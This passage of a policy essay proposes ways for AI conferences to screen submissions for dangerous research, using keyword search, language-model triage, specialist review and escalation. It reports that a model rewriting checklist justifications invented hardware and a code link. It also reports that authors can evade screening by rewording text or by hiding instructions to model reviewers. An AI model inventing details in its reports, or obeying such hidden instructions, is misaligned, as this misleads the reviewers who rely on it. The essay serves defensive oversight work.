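If dangerous papers are ten times rarer than assumed, the search still takes about 1,300 hours, because nearly all of it goes to reading harmless papers. Specialists would then read about 125 harmless papers for each dangerous one, and would probably start clearing them without much thought.

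The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the search marks 1 percent of harmless papers. Each extra percentage point adds 216 papers and about 1,300 hours of review. If a search marks too many papers, an ethics chair should look at each one for ten minutes before assigning specialists. Ethics chairs at the ACL's conferences already do this with flagged papers.

The most thorough alternative, having two specialists read every submission, would take about 129,000 hours. Hantke and colleagues suggest that ethics committees could check random samples if they cannot cover everything. Sampling could reveal common problems, such as poor descriptions of consent, but it would miss nearly all rare ones. If the search has missed four papers among 21,000, a yearly sample of 200 would include one of them about once in 25 years.

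### Language models in the search

A keyword search would find the subjects on the list but not the effects, so a language model would have to read the papers that the search picks out. Cost is no longer an obstacle. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AAAI conference gave all 22,977 papers under full review an AI review in less than a day, for under a dollar each. These reviews covered technical quality, not misuse. Of the committee members who answered a survey, 47 percent agreed that the AI had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49 percent agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught.

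The closest trial of a misuse screen comes from biology. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 preprints for terms from official lists of hazards and found matches in 2,361, or 4.5 percent. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then scored the 1,000 most recent matches three times each, from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, and 23.2 percent averaged 3 or higher on at least one criterion. If those 1,000 were typical of all the matches, the two stages together would flag about 1 percent of all the preprints, close to the share the assumed search would flag.

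The trial offers no such support for the 80 percent. No large group of experts checked the scores, so nobody knows how many dangerous papers the search missed or how many of the marked ones were dangerous. The model clearly recognized irrelevant work, giving an average score of 0.02 to 500 random preprints that the keywords had not selected. It was less consistent on the relevant papers. Its agreement with itself across the three runs ranged from 0.33 to 0.80, depending on the criterion, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A second model gave the keyword-selected papers an average of 0.19, compared with GPT-4.1's 1.16, so a conference that changed models without resetting its threshold could end up marking a very different set of papers.

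Researchers who write systematic reviews have more experience sorting papers by machine. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4 found 76 percent of the relevant papers and correctly excluded 91 percent of the irrelevant ones. At those rates, a conference would catch about 16 of its 22 dangerous papers but wrongly flag 1,940 others, and fully reviewing all the flagged papers would take 11,700 hours. Newer models should do better than GPT-4, but judging whether a paper is dangerous is harder than judging whether it is relevant to a topic.

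Published accuracy figures can hide this problem. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) criticizes the practice of reporting overall accuracy when the papers sought are rare. A program that flagged nothing would classify 99.9 percent of the conference's submissions correctly.

Models have done well at checking documents against written rules. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review*, three models answered 32 standard questions about the participant information sheets in each of six clinical trial applications. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, took about seven minutes per application, though all three invented some details. Models have done less well at judging danger. *SciHazard* (2026) reports that automated judges of scientific hazards often lack expertise and rely on superficial features of the text, and that their scores came closer to those of experts when they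 could look up relevant facts. *Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that models cannot yet judge misuse risks fairly or reliably without human help.

The chairs can reduce some of these errors. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) warns against giving models screening criteria that nobody has refined for the purpose, and notes that using several models helps avoid missing papers. A conference could send a paper on for further review if any of three models flagged it, though this would produce more false positives.

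The threshold matters as much as the choice of model. NeurIPS (2026) had to choose one when the chairs of its position paper track, which takes argumentative essays, used a detector to enforce a ban on AI-written papers. On the default setting, 42.7 percent of submissions scored at least 90 percent. To avoid false accusations, the chairs had the detector examine the text in shorter passages, and only 12.7 percent scored that high. But the number of papers reaching that score also fell from ten to seven among ten that the chairs had ChatGPT write. When screening for misuse, chairs should accept more false positives than this track did, because at first a marked paper is only read by a person.

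### How authors could evade the search

An author can describe a dangerous method in harmless language, or run the paper through a similar model and reword it until the model flags nothing. When Goldberg and colleagues tested the 2024 NeurIPS checklist assistant, they had a second model rewrite authors' justifications over three rounds without changing the papers. Scores rose on 14 of 15 questions. The rewritten justifications included made-up computer hardware and a made-up web address for code that did not exist.

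Authors can also hide instructions to the model in text that human readers cannot see. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) found that models used as reviewers were vulnerable to these instructions, and notes that ICLR now treats hiding them as research misconduct.

The chairs can make evasion harder by screening only the text visible on the page and by having the model assess the methods and results without the authors' account of the risks. They should also keep the exact instructions to the model private, even though the list of topics is public. These steps will not stop a determined author, but most people who write dangerous papers probably have not noticed the danger and so have no reason to hide it.

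Confidentiality is a more ordinary problem. According to *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026), two large American funders, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, forbid their reviewers to put unpublished proposals into outside AI tools, because the funders would lose control over where the ideas end up. A conference can run an open model on its own computers or, as the position paper track did, use a supplier that agrees by contract to keep no data. It should also restrict access to the results, because a ranked list of the year's most dangerous unpublished papers is itself dangerous.

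The chairs should use models only to add papers to the ethics review pile, not to reject papers or cancel a reviewer's flag.

### Step 3: two specialists and a record of past cases

Two specialists in the paper's subject should each write a judgment before seeing the other's. In 2021, ethics reviewers could read each other's comments and still disagreed about a quarter of papers. The form should require the specialists to state what somebody could do with the paper that they could not do before, what else that person would need, and whether the benefit of publishing outweighs the harm. Hospital boards often skipped that last question when they were not required to answer it.

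If the two disagree, a third specialist should review the paper. Everyone should have access to one-page summaries of past cases and explain any departure from them. *Chat-IRB?*, an interview about language models for research ethics boards, describes a model that could support this. It would prompt a board to justify its decision further when that decision departs from precedent. Reviewers could still overrule a bad precedent.

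The main alternative is a small standing committee, like those at security conferences. It would probably be more consistent, but its blind spots would affect every paper. Assigning two specialists to each of the 233 papers in the search example would require 466 reviews, or about 94 people reviewing five papers each. If a quarter of the pairs disagreed, third reviews would add about 60 more reviews. This workload is manageable, since NeurIPS had 641 ethics reviewers in 2025.

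Finding the right people will be harder. In 2021, Bengio and colleagues wanted two ethics reviews for each of 264 flagged papers, but 48 papers got only one and 14 got none. They had plenty of experts on fairness, but this screen needs chemists, security researchers and people who investigate fraud. The security researchers Hantke and colleagues interviewed strongly supported bringing in outside experts, rating the idea 4.6 out of 5 on average. USENIX Security had already paired philosophers with technical members in 2025, and two interviewees said the pairing worked well.

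### Step 4: confidential escalation for severe cases

If either specialist thinks a paper could contribute to deaths or comparable harm, they should send the details directly to the ethics chair rather than enter them in the reviewing system, where everyone assigned to the paper could read them. A group of four or five people, including the program chairs and outside experts in the subject, would then decide what to do about the paper. The group should first ask the authors to hold back the preprint and code while it decides.

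In the H5N1 dispute, nobody had the authority to decide who could see the withheld details. A conference should therefore decide in advance who would keep such material. In most cases, that will have to be the authors' institution.

The alternative is to refer severe cases to a government, which may know more about weapons than academic reviewers do. But the authors may come from several countries, and some will not trust the government the conference picks. The group could consult officials if the authors agree, and still make the decision.

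If a conference of this size flagged papers for security concerns at the same rates as biology journals, it would have four to eight severe cases a year. At 40 hours each, these would take 160 to 320 hours of the group's time. The most likely failure is that the paper is already online when the group first meets. Another is that a member works for a competitor of the authors, so anyone with such a connection must stand aside.

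### Step 5: remedies that match the danger

An added paragraph on risks should not be enough for papers that specialists consider dangerous, because authors often acknowledge risks without addressing them. *Recognition Without Mitigation* found that, among 31 papers on AI hacking agents whose authors acknowledged that the work was dual-use, 77 percent reported no concrete countermeasure. Nine papers described ways around AI models' safeguards, and none of their authors had reported the problem to the company behind the model. A conference could easily have made such a report a condition of acceptance.

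The chairs should choose the mildest remedy that would make misuse harder, starting with disclosing the weakness to whoever can fix it, then limiting the release of code or models, then leaving out details. The remedy should be a condition of acceptance, because authors often drop their promises after a rejection. A conference can also ask authors for evidence at short notice. The position paper track gave authors until mid-June to prove, with saved drafts, that their use of AI in 123 papers had followed the rules.

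Conferences should still be able to reject a paper if no condition on its publication would help. NeurIPS would need to change its rules, since it now reserves rejection on ethical grounds for gross violations of its Code. The new rule could allow rejection when two specialists and the escalation group agree that the danger of publishing a paper outweighs the value, even with every available safeguard.

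Rejecting all such papers would be easier to administer, but it would give authors no reason to add safeguards. Conditions take more effort to negotiate, and someone has to check them a year later. The conditions will fail when a competent reader can rebuild the withheld model from the paper.

### Step 6: yearly counts

Each year the chairs should publish how many papers the search marked and how many the reviewers flagged, by topic. They should also publish how often the specialists agreed and what happened to the papers. Outsiders still cannot tell whether NeurIPS has ever rejected a paper because it could be misused.

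Authors would learn more from anonymous summaries of individual decisions, which Hantke and colleagues recommend. But with only a few cases per topic, readers could often guess which paper a summary describes. The chairs could publish the counts immediately and release the summaries later, grouping several years of cases together. This would take a few days of work. The main risk is that people misread the numbers, as the 2023 chairs may have done when they took a lower flag rate as a sign that authors were being more careful.

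### Step 7: regular tests

Before every deadline, the chairs should test the search on papers they already know to be dangerous or harmless. With 100 dangerous papers and 1,000 harmless ones, they could measure an 80 percent catch rate to within about 8 percentage points, and a 1 percent rate of wrongly flagging harmless papers to within about 0.6 percentage points. The position paper track tested its detector in a similar way on 159 papers from a conference held before ChatGPT existed, and the detector flagged none of them.

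This takes much less work than planting test papers among the submissions and uses none of the reviewers' time, but it tests only the search. The chairs would still need planted papers or duplicate reviews every few years to test the reviewers. The results may also overstate how well the search works, because the language model was probably trained on text about the famous cases and may recognize a paper by its reputation. The test set should therefore include invented abstracts and recent papers that few people have discussed.

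### Sharing the work across conferences

Most authors submit to several conferences, so conferences would benefit from using the same list, definitions and form. Their forms are already similar. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reproduces the ICML 2026 review form, where the ethics flag is optional and one category is "Inappropriate Potential Applications & Impact", with human rights as the example. NeurIPS used the same category and example in 2021. If both conferences added "misuse" with the same wording, they could compare and combine their results.

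Half of the security researchers interviewed by Hantke and colleagues complained that conferences keep changing their guidelines, and one said that program chairs run too many experiments without evaluating them. The interviewees liked the idea of one ethics committee for all four leading security conferences, rating it 4 out of 5 on average, but doubted that it could work with such tight schedules and separate managements. Hantke and colleagues recommend a steering body to maintain shared policies and training materials and advise on difficult projects at the design stage, with each conference still deciding its own cases. AI conferences could set up a similar body, which could also maintain the list, the past cases and the test set, since volunteers who change every year are likely to neglect them.

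Other institutions are better placed for parts of the job:

- **Funders** can ask about listed topics before the work starts and hold back money until they get an answer, as Stanford's panel does. They could use models for a first pass too. According to *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026), the funder La Caixa already uses them to pick out weak proposals, with a quick human check before rejection.
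- **Universities** can protect research participants and advise their own staff early.
- **Companies** control the release of their models, and see dangerous work that nobody submits to a conference.

Conferences would then mostly catch what the others had missed. Nishi and colleagues go further and suggest that conferences could require an ethics submission before the full paper. Requiring this of every project would be unmanageable, but it might work for the few topics on the list. A voluntary version probably wouldn't work. Two senior interviewees in Hantke and colleagues' study recalled a service that answered authors' ethics questions in advance but closed because few people were interested.

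### Objections

Researchers, including those who build defenses, may avoid listed topics. Alikhani and Prabhakaran warn that too many flags can hold back valuable research. In the example, the search would mark 216 harmless papers, a third as many as the flags do. The chairs can reduce the damage further by hiding the mark from the ordinary reviewers and the area chair until the specialists have confirmed a problem. A mistaken mark should not count against anyone. Some researchers will still choose safer subjects, and nobody has measured how many.

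The process also gives a few people the power to suppress research, and the secrecy of severe cases makes that power hard to check. They might use it against a rival laboratory or an unwelcome political finding. Limited terms, a public list, written reasons for the authors and an appeal to someone outside the original group would help. The steering body could also have an outsider read the confidential files each year and report publicly on whether the group had followed its own rules. Some risk of abuse would remain, which is a good reason to keep the list short.

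Authors who dislike a decision can go to another conference. If conferences shared a form, they could require authors to tell the new conference's ethics chair, in confidence, about earlier misuse concerns, as Nishi and colleagues propose, though dishonest authors could leave these out. Conferences that use the same submission platform could look for matching papers, but Nishi and colleagues found that authors often change titles and co-authors, and had to compare 601 likely pairs by hand to confirm 446 matches. Authors could also still turn to preprint servers or to conferences that don't take part.

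Researchers in many countries have no ethics board. *EthicAlly* (2025) reports that social scientists in parts of Europe and in poorer countries lack the support to meet the demands of leading journals and funders, and it presents an AI tool to help authors plan their studies. A conference that required a board's approval would exclude some careful researchers and do almost nothing to prevent misuse, because boards do not assess that risk. The chairs should instead ask everyone the same written questions and offer an adviser to authors whose institutions have none. Authors at large companies will still have lawyers to help them answer, so specialists should judge the safeguards rather than how well the answers are written.
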